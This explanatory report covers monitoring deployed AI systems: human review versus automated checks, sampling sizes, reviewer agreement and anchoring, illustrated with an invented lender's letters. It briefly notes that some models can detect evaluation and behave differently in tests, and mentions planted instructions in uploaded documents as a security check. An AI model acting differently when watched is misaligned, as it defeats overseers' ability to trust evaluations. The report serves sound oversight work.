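# Human review and automated evaluation for monitoring deployed AI systems

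## What does monitoring a deployed AI system involve?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means checking how it performs in real use. Lenders, hospitals, retailers and public agencies run systems that score applications, answer customers and draft letters, often in volumes too large for staff to read in full. They need to know whether the outputs reaching people are correct, fair and lawful. In human review, people read some outputs, usually a sample and usually after release, and judge them against written criteria. In automated evaluation, software checks or scores outputs without a person reading them. An organisation can use either method or combine them.

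In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The document defines a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation. It defines monitoring as any measurement, continuous or occasional, of the system and the components it interacts with directly. This excludes wider questions, such as how fast AI spreads through the economy.

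In a hypothetical example, a lender makes 100,000 automated credit decisions a month. A language model, an AI system that produces text, writes each applicant a letter explaining the decision, and 1 in 100 of these explanations is wrong. A letter might cite a short credit history, for example, when the scoring system had marked the applicant down for high debts. Each month 1,000 people receive a wrong explanation, but the lender does not know this because nearly all of the 100,000 letters read well.

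### Why testing before release is not enough

The lender would presumably have tested the model on some past applications before letting it write to customers. Such tests are good at catching faults that somebody thought to look for. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing language model applications, describes monitoring in live use as a complementary way to find new kinds of failure and shifts that the test set did not cover.

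New failures turn up partly because real inputs differ from test inputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests used in safety testing, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries, and a measure based on meaning gave almost the same gap. Some of that gap is expected because the test prompts imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. The paper acknowledges that the prompts could resemble real attack traffic. Its more general point, which also applies to the lender, is that a clean test result carries over to live use only if someone has grounds for thinking that the test cases resemble the live ones.

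A model can answer the same question differently in live use than in testing. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste set prompts into their own accounts, where the product may draw on stored memories or past searches. The researchers also gave the prompts to the same models with no user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a history and 35% of the time in users' accounts. A recommendation has no right answer, so this difference is evidence of variation, not error. But answers also varied more in users' accounts on two medical multiple-choice questions, which do have right answers. The researchers picked those questions because the answers already varied, so the result can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Newer models have since replaced the two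 in the study.

Outputs also vary from one run to the next. Language models normally choose each word partly by chance. An operator can turn this randomness down to zero, but that does not always help, because the provider's computers process requests in batches and the mix of other users' requests in a batch can change the result (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). The overall success rate may hardly change even when individual results do. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), researchers had GPT-5 write test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. About 96% of the test cases were valid each time, but the number of valid cases stayed the same across the runs for only 33 of the requirements. For other systems, *Stochastic CHAOS* cites experiments in which accuracy on an unchanged test suite changed by double-digit percentages between runs.

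So one successful trial is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) shows that a system with a 75% chance of success on each try has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The lender's system could produce a sound letter from an applicant's file in testing and a faulty one from the same file in March.

Monitoring also involves tracking drift, which is change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy. A provider may release a new version of a model under the same name, so that the lender's letters change even though the lender has altered nothing. A new loan product might also bring in self-employed applicants whose files look unlike anything in the original tests. Rao and colleagues mention that researchers have found some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so these models may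 behave differently in a test.

Practice has lagged behind these arguments, at least in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. It describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

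### NIST's six categories and its open question

NIST AI 800-4 groups monitoring into six categories, based on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with federal staff, AI developers, companies that deploy AI, outside evaluators and academics. The right-hand column below applies each category to the invented lender.

| Category | What it asks | An example at the lender |
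|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do the letters give the true reasons for the decision? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Does every applicant get a letter on time? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do applicants understand the letters? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Can an applicant plant instructions in an uploaded document? |
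| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Do the letters contain what lending law demands? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Does the system shut some communities out of credit? |

Checking the content of the letters mostly involves functionality and compliance. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners had more trouble with how to measure functionality than with what to measure. For compliance, the greater trouble was with what to measure, and the topic took up a smaller share of both the discussion and the literature. The lender has both problems, because it must decide what counts as a faulty letter before it can look for one.

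One question NIST leaves open is how to balance and integrate automated monitoring with human-validated monitoring. One workshop participant asked for the "Goldilocks" point between automated testing and people probing the system by hand. Participants described obstacles to both approaches. People are expensive and may not keep up with the volume of outputs. Automated checks often lack ground truth, a trusted record of the right answer to compare an output with, because in live use such records tend to arrive late, cost a lot or not exist.

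NIST AI 800-4 collects opinions and published findings but does not test any monitoring method. It is good evidence that specialists had not agreed on the balance between human review and automated evaluation, but weaker evidence that nobody could work out a balance for a particular case. The disagreement remained in November 2026, when a literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, again listed these questions as open: when to call in a person, which cases should come first, who should review them, and how to settle disagreements between reviewers.

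### Three roles for people

"Human oversight" of an AI system can refer to three different jobs. Someone may review a sample of outputs after release, have to approve each case before it takes effect, or reconsider a case because the person affected has appealed.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a useful test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect without that person, they are a "gate", and the term "human in the loop" properly applies only to them. If the system carries on by default and the person can only step in to correct it, they are a "switch". Someone who reads last week's letters is a weak corrector, because the applicants already have those letters, though the review can lead the lender to change the system and so change future letters. The distinction doesn't depend on how much time has passed. If the lender held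 back each day's letters until a reviewer had looked through them, the reviewer could still stop a bad one.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, makes similar distinctions in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) counts human involvement as meaningful only if a person with the authority to change the decision assesses it every time, before it applies. Ad hoc spot checks don't meet this standard because they miss some decisions. A companion page, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), covers appeals, which it calls "human intervention" and distinguishes from "human involvement". Spot checks cannot replace appeals either, because an appeal begins when the affected person asks for it.

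A lender that sends 100,000 letters a month and reads 1,000 of them afterwards has not given any applicant a human decision or an appeal. If it chose the 1,000 at random, it may have learned something about the other 99,000.

Appeals also provide some information about how well the system works. The ICO advises organisations to track their outcomes, because regularly overturned decisions may indicate a fault in the system. However, the share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to how often the system fails, because applicants who are given a false but plausible reason for being refused a loan see no cause to appeal, and neither do those approved by mistake.

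The same employee can hold more than one of these jobs, which Baum and Laux regard as a problem that organisations should design their processes to avoid. For example, an approver who later reviews a sample of approved letters is checking their own decisions.

### Kinds of automated evaluation

The software side also covers several different things:

- Rule checks are pieces of code that test for fixed properties, such as whether a letter contains a required paragraph or has the right format.
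- Record checks compare what an output states with the organisation's own data, for instance whether the income in the letter matches the income on file.
- LLM judges are large language models that grade another system's outputs against written instructions.
- Drift statistics compare this month's inputs or outputs with an earlier period's and raise an alarm when the pattern moves.
- Online experiments give two versions of a system to different groups of customers and compare the results.

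Anthropic describes code-based grading as fast, cheap and reproducible, but prone to marking valid answers wrong when they take an unexpected form. It considers model-based grading more flexible but says it needs to be calibrated against human graders. Many of these checks can run both before and after release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends logging the same measures at both stages, so that a gap between them gives early warning that something has changed.

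### Measuring failures and catching them

Organizations monitor a deployed AI system to estimate how often it fails, so that managers can decide whether it is fit to run and whether it is getting worse. They also monitor it to catch individual failures so that somebody can correct them. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) calls for medical monitoring that both detects drift and intercepts severe failures before they cause wider harm.

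A method that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other. Suppose the lender's staff read 1,000 letters drawn at random. They should find about 10 faulty ones, which suggests a failure rate of around 1%. They can extend that estimate to the whole month because every letter had the same chance of selection. But about 990 other faulty letters have gone out unread, so the review is nearly useless for catching failures.

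Now suppose the staff read 1,000 letters that looked risky and find 300 faulty ones. They have caught 30 times as many, but they cannot conclude that 30% of all letters are faulty, because they picked the worst-looking ones. They know only that at least 0.3% are faulty, because they have not read the rest. *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide based on questions from more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends starting with a random sample and also using existing automated checks to find problem cases for people to read.

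Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much the system has been used. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and usage may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the beginning. If the lender kept only the letters that drew complaints, it could not later work out what share of all its letters was faulty.

Automated checks can examine every letter, which seems to serve both purposes at once. Whether they do depends on their errors. Suppose that the lender runs a check over the whole month's letters, with these results (also invented):

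| | Faulty letters | Sound letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags the letter | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Check passes the letter | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- The failure rate is the share of all letters that are faulty: 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%.
- Sensitivity is the share of faulty letters that the check flags: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.
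- Specificity is the share of sound letters that the check passes: 94,050 out of 99,000, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of flagged letters that really are faulty: 800 out of 5,750, or about 14%.

The check has 100% coverage because it examines every letter, but it still misses a fifth of the faults. Its specificity seems high, but its precision is low because sound letters outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on sound letters produces many false alarms. Accuracy alone would hide these problems. The check classifies 94.85% of letters correctly, while a check that passed every letter would classify 99% correctly and catch no faults.

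The check may well be useful for catching failures. Staff who read the 5,750 flagged letters would find 800 faulty ones, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 58. But the share of letters flagged is a bad measure of the failure rate. The check flags 5.75% of letters when 1% are faulty. If the true failure rate doubled to 2%, the flagged share would rise only to 6.5%. If the failure rate stayed at 1% and specificity fell from 95% to 94%, the flagged share would rise further, to 6.74%. A manager who relied on the flagged share could miss a doubling of faults, or raise the alarm when only the check had changed.

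The lender also cannot work out all four measures from the flagged letters alone. Reading them gives the precision, but sensitivity depends on the 200 faulty letters that the check passed, which are among 94,250 letters that nobody has a reason to open. A reviewer sampling those letters at random would find a faulty one about every 470 letters.

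## How is a human review programme designed?

Reviewing a random sample of letters can reveal faults that an automated check missed, but only if the reviewers can recognise a faulty letter and broadly agree on which letters are faulty. The lender must therefore decide several things before the review starts, including what counts as one item and what happens when a letter fails.

### The unit and the evidence

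The smallest unit of review is a single output, such as one letter. For a chatbot, the unit may be a whole conversation, because a wrong answer in the fifth message can come from a misunderstanding in the first. *AI Evals* recommends working from the "trace", the complete record of messages, document searches and software actions between a user's first request and the final response. The lender's equivalent is the case file: the application, the credit report, the factors the scoring system recorded, and the letter.

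The unit of review determines which faults a reviewer can find. Someone who sees only the letter can check its tone and clarity, but needs the scoring record to tell whether the reason it gives is true. Even a full case file covers only one applicant, so it cannot show whether the lender treats one group worse than another.

Larger units also tire reviewers. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The team asked teaching experts to rate the chatbot's responses, which meant reading each full conversation, deciding which criteria applied, and giving a reason for each rating. This proved too tedious, and the developers took over the grading.

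A better review screen can reduce reviewers' effort. *AI Evals* advises keeping the necessary evidence in one place, collapsing minor details and linking claims to their sources. The lender could show each reason in the letter next to the matching line of the scoring record. Without such help, reviewers may judge by appearance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who scored AI answers over several rounds relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references.

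### Reading before writing criteria

Practitioners advise reading raw outputs before writing the criteria. *AI Evals* suggests that a domain expert work through a varied pool of about 100 records, reading at least the first 30 without AI assistance. The expert writes free-form notes on whatever looks wrong, groups the notes into types of failure and counts them, and keeps reading until no new types appear. The team then writes detailed criteria and decides what to automate.

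One argument for this order is that reviewers with a checklist may overlook problems that are not on it. Another is that teams who automate first tend to build checks for failures they have imagined. Handing the first reading to a language model can hide specific problems. In an example from the guide, users keep complaining about "lag", but the model files the complaints under general performance issues, so the team never learns that slow responses are a recurring problem.

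The guide's advice rests on its authors' experience, not on a controlled comparison, and they sell a course on the subject. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, gives the advice some support through interviews with 19 other practitioners who build products on language models. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks", trying the system and noting their reactions. One of them turned his reactions into explicit criteria by asking what he had liked or disliked.

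Informal judgement works less well as volume grows. *Evaluating AI Agents at Production Scale* (Kryzhanouski, 2025) describes a company whose AI system generates thousands of mobile apps a day. At first, engineers tried a few apps and said which model felt better. This stopped working as the company grew, because "better" sometimes meant fewer crashes and sometimes a nicer appearance.

If 1 in 100 of the lender's explanations is wrong, a random sample of 30 letters has a 74% chance of containing no wrong explanations. The lender's first batch should therefore include letters that drew complaints or look unusual, alongside some random ones.

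The criteria also need precise wording. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues discovered that designers, product managers and engineers had been talking about "completely different things". A criterion such as "Every reason in the letter appears among the main reasons in the scoring record" leaves much less room for that kind of confusion than "The explanation is accurate".

### Pass/fail marks, graded scales and severity

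*AI Evals* recommends pass/fail marks over ratings from 1 to 5. Reviewers disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, they often choose the middle when unsure, and detecting a change takes a larger sample. A rating can also hide the reviewer's reason for giving it. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* gave one answer the same score for different reasons: it was out of date, incomplete, or off topic.

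Some evidence supports graded scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that scores from people and from LLM judges matched best on a scale of 0 to 5. The people rated overall quality on tasks such as summarisation and could give fractional scores. Such a scale may suit clarity, which comes in degrees, but it seems less suited to judging whether a letter gives the true reason for a refusal.

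A single pass/fail mark for the whole letter would also lose information that separate marks for each criterion would keep. An interviewee who worked on legal research told van der Maden and colleagues that thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback could not show which failure had occurred.

Each criterion needs a severity level, because separate marks alone count a misspelt street name and a false reason for refusal as equal failures. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) sorts the content of an answer into what it must have, should have and should avoid. *AI Evals* suggests one pass rate for failures that should block a release and another for failures the organisation can tolerate. It discourages complicated weighted scores, because a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 does not show what has improved.

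The lender's criteria might look like this:

| Criterion | Evidence needed | Severity of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every reason given is among the main reasons for the decision | Scoring record | Critical: correct the letter and search for similar cases |
| Figures match the applicant's file | Application and credit report | Critical if the figure affected the decision, otherwise moderate |
| An applicant could tell what counted against them | Letter | Moderate: fix in the next update |
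| Spelling and layout are correct | Letter | Minor: record it |

### Who reviews

*AI Evals* advises most small and medium-sized companies to make one domain expert the final judge of quality. A single expert can set a consistent standard quickly, but there are no other reviewers' marks to reveal that expert's mistakes. The guide says larger organisations may need several reviewers, and it warns against outsourcing the work to people who do not know the product, except for well-defined tasks. For example, an outside firm could check that a credit refusal letter contains a required paragraph, but judging the reasons for the refusal requires someone who understands credit.

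Reviewers should also be independent of the people who built the system. When the developers in the chatbot study took over from the experts, they began grading their own product. At the lender, whoever wrote the letter-writing model's instructions should not decide whether its letters pass, and neither should anyone whose bonus depends on the pass rate. When reviewers compare two versions of a system, Dietz recommends hiding the versions' names and showing outputs in random order, so that nobody can favour the version the team hopes to deploy.

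A reviewer cannot judge from credit expertise alone how a letter will come across to its recipient. One team interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising, which the developers had not noticed. The lender could ask credit staff whether the reasons in its letters are true, and ask people more like its applicants whether the letters are clear.

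### Shared cases, double review and adjudication

Reviewers learn to apply the criteria by marking the same cases. *AI Evals* recommends that they first mark them independently, then compare marks and identify which part of the criteria caused each disagreement. They add a definition, rule or example to settle similar cases, and mark the affected cases again. They repeat this until agreement is consistently high.

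Suppose a letter gives the reason as "insufficient income", but the reason in the scoring record is that income was too low relative to debt. One reviewer passes the letter because income was part of the problem. The other fails it because the applicant might not realise that paying off a loan could help. The lender could add a rule that a letter fails if it mentions only one side of a ratio.

After training, two people can continue to mark a portion of the letters without seeing each other's marks, which is called double review. If they still disagree after discussion, a domain expert adjudicates by making the final decision and recording the reason. The lender should keep both the original and final marks so that it can measure how often reviewers disagreed.

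### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers independently mark 100 explanations, including some that the lender added because they looked suspect:

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A passes | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Reviewer A fails | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. However, both reviewers pass nearly everything, so they would agree often even if their marks had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

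κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer passes 93% of the explanations and fails 7%. By chance, both would pass 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.49% of them and both would fail 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49%. Chance agreement is therefore 86.98%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

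The low figure points to a real problem. Of the 12 explanations that at least one reviewer failed, both reviewers failed only two. If the review is meant to find faulty letters, 90% agreement overstates how well the reviewers agree on which letters are faulty.

But kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the reviewers had both passed 45 explanations, both failed 45 and split on the other 10, five each way, they would still agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa is also unstable when counts are small. In the original table, moving one explanation from "both pass" to "both fail" would raise kappa from 0.23 to 0.32. The lender should report the full table along with kappa, and be wary of comparing kappas from sets with different shares of failures.

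Clear-cut tasks can produce much higher kappa values. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two annotators judged whether pairs of entries referred to the same thing. Kappa was 0.73 for pairs that truly matched and 0.89 for pairs that did not.

Even careful reviewers may disagree because the criteria are unclear or the cases are ambiguous. If the criteria are unclear, a better rule should reduce disagreement on a fresh set of letters. If the cases are ambiguous, two reviewers could understand the rule and still differ on whether an ordinary applicant would understand "limited credit experience". Further training might make them agree without making either of them right. The lender could instead mark such letters as borderline or replace the phrase with a clearer one.

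High agreement does not show that reviewers are right either. The two annotators in the matching study agreed closely on the pairs that did not match, but their combined scores were correct for only 83% of those pairs.

### Hidden test cases

To check accuracy as well as agreement, the lender can slip letters with known answers into the normal queue. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used this method in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with crowd workers who labelled themes in excerpts from community conversations. Each worker had about 20 excerpts to label, plus two hidden questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks. Questions that easy can expose inattention or a basic misunderstanding, but they are a poor test of skill on hard cases, so the lender would also need some difficult letters whose answers an expert had already settled.

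A review programme can check how consistent each reviewer is by repeating some items without telling them. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), a study of demographic framing in AI-written text, one person unknowingly scored some items twice. The second score matched the first exactly 54% of the time and came within one point 86% of the time. If the lender's reviewers were that inconsistent, some of the disagreement between them would probably come from inconsistency rather than differences of opinion.

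### When the criteria change

Even trained reviewers change their standards as they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this "criteria drift". They asked nine practitioners to build automated checks for a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. As participants graded the outputs, they thought of new criteria and reinterpreted old ones. Two began by requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. One participant gave a bad grade to an output they no longer considered bad, just to be consistent with their earlier grades.

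The longest session lasted little more than an hour, so the sessions cannot show whether a permanent team would eventually settle its criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that it would, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see, and the outputs change whenever someone changes the model or its instructions. They suggest regrading earlier outputs after the criteria change. *AI Evals* gives similar advice, but Shankar helped teach the course it is based on, so the two sources are not independent.

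Szymanski and colleagues later observed the same tendency in teaching experts, who reworded criteria after comparing the chatbot's answers with an LLM judge's scores. They made only small changes, partly because they could not immediately see how new wording would affect the scores.

Reviewers' marks can shift even when the criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea as a control. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, but individual ratings were only moderately consistent (a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings). Between rounds, the team tuned its system to the first set of ratings. The second batch of ideas appeared to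 be better, but the improvement vanished once the team corrected for the change in the control's ratings. Judging research ideas depends more on taste than judging the reasons in a refusal letter, so the lender might see less drift, but it could use the same kind of control.

Suppose reviewers fail 10 of 1,000 letters in January. In February the lender adds its rule about ratios, and in March the reviewers fail 16 of 1,000. Before concluding that the model got worse, they should mark the January letters again under the new rule. If 15 of those now fail, nearly all of the increase came from the rule. Recording which version of the criteria applied to each mark makes this comparison possible.

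To catch unrecorded drift in reviewers' standards, the lender can hide some old letters among the new ones. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, two annotators labelled phrases and unknowingly saw 80 of them again. One annotator repeated the original label for 61 of the 80, and the other for 67. The share of phrases from recent papers that one annotator called annoying also rose from 5.6% to 10% between two batches labelled on different days. Random ordering spreads such drift across all groups of items, so it protects comparisons between groups better than it protects absolute rates. The lender would therefore be safer comparing letters to salaried and self-employed applicants within one month than comparing one month with another.

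*AI Evals* treats the loss of comparability between scores as acceptable and recommends tracking long-term progress with business measures, such as customer retention. That may suit a consumer app, but the lender would learn little from such measures, or from appeals, about false reasons that sound plausible.

### Judging before seeing the automated score

If the lender also runs an automated check, it has to decide when reviewers see the result. Dietz argues that reviewers should form their own opinion first. Otherwise they may anchor on the machine's answer and adjust too little from it, or simply approve it when short of time. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with invented criminal cases. When the AI advice was wrong, 66% of participants who judged before seeing it were correct, against 37% of those who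 judged after seeing it. Participants did benefit from correct advice.

Anchoring is especially harmful when people's labels are meant to test the software. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels for conversation excerpts with people's, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people working unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, even though its own labels were the same in both comparisons.

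The suggestions also made people agree with each other more. All five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and 38% when the labels were already highlighted on screen. High agreement between the lender's reviewers would therefore mean little if both had seen the same automated score. The workers in this study were not specialists and the task was subjective, so the effect on credit staff checking a letter against a record might be smaller.

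The lender can have reviewers record a mark and a reason before they see the automated result. If they then change their minds, the system should store the second mark separately. Reviewers can also guess the result if their queue contains only letters that software flagged, so it should include unflagged letters. LLM judges should also score without seeing earlier results. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that showing a judge a randomly chosen score, presented as an earlier one, compromised its independence.

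Dietz proposes a tool that divides the marking between experts and software, because giving long answers a single overall score is tiring and produces inconsistent results. Experts read sample outputs and highlight or note the points that matter. A language model may tidy the wording of each point but may not propose its own. The tool then shows which outputs would match each point, so the expert can adjust any that are too broad or too narrow. Software then checks every output for every point.

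This lets someone trace the criterion behind each automated mark to a human decision. However, Dietz describes a prototype and does not test whether it produces more accurate evaluations. The prototype also needs a separate list of points for each question. The lender could not write a list for each of 100,000 applicants, so its experts would need general rules that software could apply to each applicant's record.

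After the first 30 records, *AI Evals* lets an AI agent suggest further failures for the expert to accept or reject, which is the arrangement Dietz warns about. This is a reasonable way to find more examples of a fault, but a poor way to produce the labels used to measure the failure rate or test an automated check. The guide itself says that people should validate every label used to test an LLM judge.

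### What happens to a finding

A review achieves little if nobody acts on it. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. Some results, such as "patronising", were too vague for a developer to know what to change. Others were specific but hard to trace to a cause, because the fault could lie in the model, its instructions or the documents it received. When one interviewee asked what the team would do about a quality score of 0.5, the best answer was that they would "monitor for trends".

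The lender's reviewers should record which criterion a letter failed, how serious the failure was and what evidence showed it. *AI Evals* advises them not to investigate causes while reading, because it slows them down and distracts them from describing the problem. Someone else can then find out whether the scoring record was wrong, the software sent the model the wrong data, or the model misreported the right data. For a critical failure, staff would also send the applicant a corrected letter, search for others with the same fault and add the case to the tests that run before each release.

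The lender should agree on these responses before the first review. It might decide, for example, to report every critical failure to a named manager within a day, and to stop automatic sending if two of the same kind occur in a week, until someone has found the cause.

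## How many outputs must people review?

The number of letters the lender must read depends on what it wants to learn. Estimating the overall failure rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 letters a month. To be fairly sure of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 letters, reviewers would have to read about 30,000.

### Estimating a failure rate

Suppose reviewers read a random sample of the letters. The share they find faulty will rarely match the true failure rate exactly, because chance decides which letters they get. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of its online statistics handbook, gives the range that people most often use to express this uncertainty:

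p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of faulty letters in the sample, n is the number of letters read, and z depends on how confident the lender wants to be. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If the lender repeated the review many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated would contain the true rate.

The part after the ± sign is the margin of error, d. Squaring both sides of d = z√(p(1 − p)/n) and solving for n gives the sample size:

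n = z²p(1 − p)/d²

The lender expects a failure rate of 1% and wants a margin of error of half a percentage point, so n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², which is 1,521.3. It therefore needs to read 1,522 letters and can expect about 15 of them to be faulty.

The lender has to guess p before measuring it. If the true rate were 2%, the same margin would take 3,012 letters, so it is safer to guess high. Halving the margin to a quarter of a point has an even larger effect, quadrupling the original sample to 6,086 letters.

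The simple formula for the range works badly when reviewers find very few faults. If 1 letter in a sample of 100 is faulty, it gives a range of −0.95% to 2.95%, but a failure rate cannot be negative. NIST prefers the Wilson method, which uses a longer formula but never gives a negative lower limit and suits almost any sample size. For 1 fault in 100, it gives 0.2% to 5.4%. For 15 faults in 1,522, it gives 0.60% to 1.62%, which is close to half a percentage point either way, so the simple formula is good enough for planning.

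Comparing two months is harder than measuring one, because both figures are uncertain. In the earlier example, reviewers failed 10 of 1,000 letters in January and 16 of 1,000 in March. The difference is 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1 point, so the rise could be due to chance even if nobody had changed the criteria.

### Why total volume barely matters

The formula assumes an endless supply of letters, so it slightly overstates the sample needed from a limited batch. If N is the total number of letters sent, the corrected sample size is n / (1 + (n − 1)/N). The table applies this correction to lenders of different sizes, all with a 1% failure rate, and compares the result with a rule of reading 10% of letters.

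| Letters a month | Reviews needed for a half-point margin | Share of all letters | Margin if the lender reads 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 604 | 60% | 1.85 points |
| 10,000 | 1,321 | 13% | 0.59 points |
| 100,000 | 1,499 | 1.5% | 0.19 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1,519 | 0.15% | 0.06 points |

Going from 100,000 letters to a million adds only 20 reviews. A randomly chosen letter is equally informative about the failure rate in either case, and the correction matters only when reviewers read a large part of the total. Reviewing a fixed percentage therefore means too many reviews for a large system and too few for a small one. Under a 10% rule, the lender with a million letters would read 100,000 for precision it probably doesn't need. The lender with 1,000 letters would read 100 and could not tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 2.5%.

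Larger organisations may still need more reviews if they want to estimate the failure rate separately for each group. If the lender wants a margin of error of half a percentage point for each of five loan products, and each has a failure rate near 1%, it needs to review roughly 1,500 letters per product.

### When reviewers find nothing

A review of a sample can find no faults even when some letters are faulty. If a share p of all letters is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen letters are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% failure rate and 300 letters, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 clean reviews, the lender can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it sends 100,000 letters a month, almost 1,000 of them could still be faulty.

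To approximate the upper limit, divide 3 by the number of clean reviews, so 300 reviews put the limit at 1% and 3,000 put it at 0.1%. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, uses the same logic. *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), an OCC booklet, instructs examiners to choose the highest rate of exceptions they would tolerate and then calculate the sample size. If they find no exceptions, they may conclude only that the true rate is below that level. If one letter in 300 is faulty, the lender's upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

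These limits also assume that reviewers recognise every faulty letter they read. If they miss a third of them, 300 clean reviews put the failure rate only below about 1.5%. ASTM's (2023) standard for calculating such limits allows for misclassification if the error rates are reliably known.

The same calculation gives the chance of seeing a rare fault at all, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| The fault occurs in | Chance of seeing it in 300 letters | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 letters | Letters needed for a 95% chance |
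|---|---|---|---|
| 1 letter in 100 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 letter in 1,000 | 26% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 1 letter in 10,000 | 3% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

Suppose that one letter in 10,000 reveals another applicant's income. About ten people a month receive such a letter, but staff who read 1,000 random letters a month will usually see none that month, and have a 30% chance of seeing none all year. The figure of 29,956 assumes an endless supply of letters. If exactly ten of the month's 100,000 letters had this fault, reading about 26,000 would be enough, but few lenders would pay for that either. For a fault this rare and serious, the lender needs to work out which letters could contain it and check those.

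### Stratified and targeted samples

For a stratified sample, the lender divides the letters into groups, such as those to salaried and self-employed applicants, and draws at random within each group. This guarantees that small groups appear in the sample and lets the lender read a larger share of the letters in a risky group.

Reviewers can also pick the letters that look risky. The OCC calls this judgmental sampling and forbids examiners to estimate a rate from it. In one of its hypothetical examples, a bank is still counting the interest on 100 commercial loans as income, and examiners want to know how many of the borrowers are in such trouble that the bank should have stopped. They read every loan in the two riskiest groups and ten from each of the others. The first four columns below come from the OCC's booklet, and the last two show the effect weighting would have.

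| Group | Loans | Read | Wrongly treated | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90 days late | 50 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rated substandard | 46 | 10 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Rated doubtful | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Poorly rated and over 90 days late | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 5 | | 9 |

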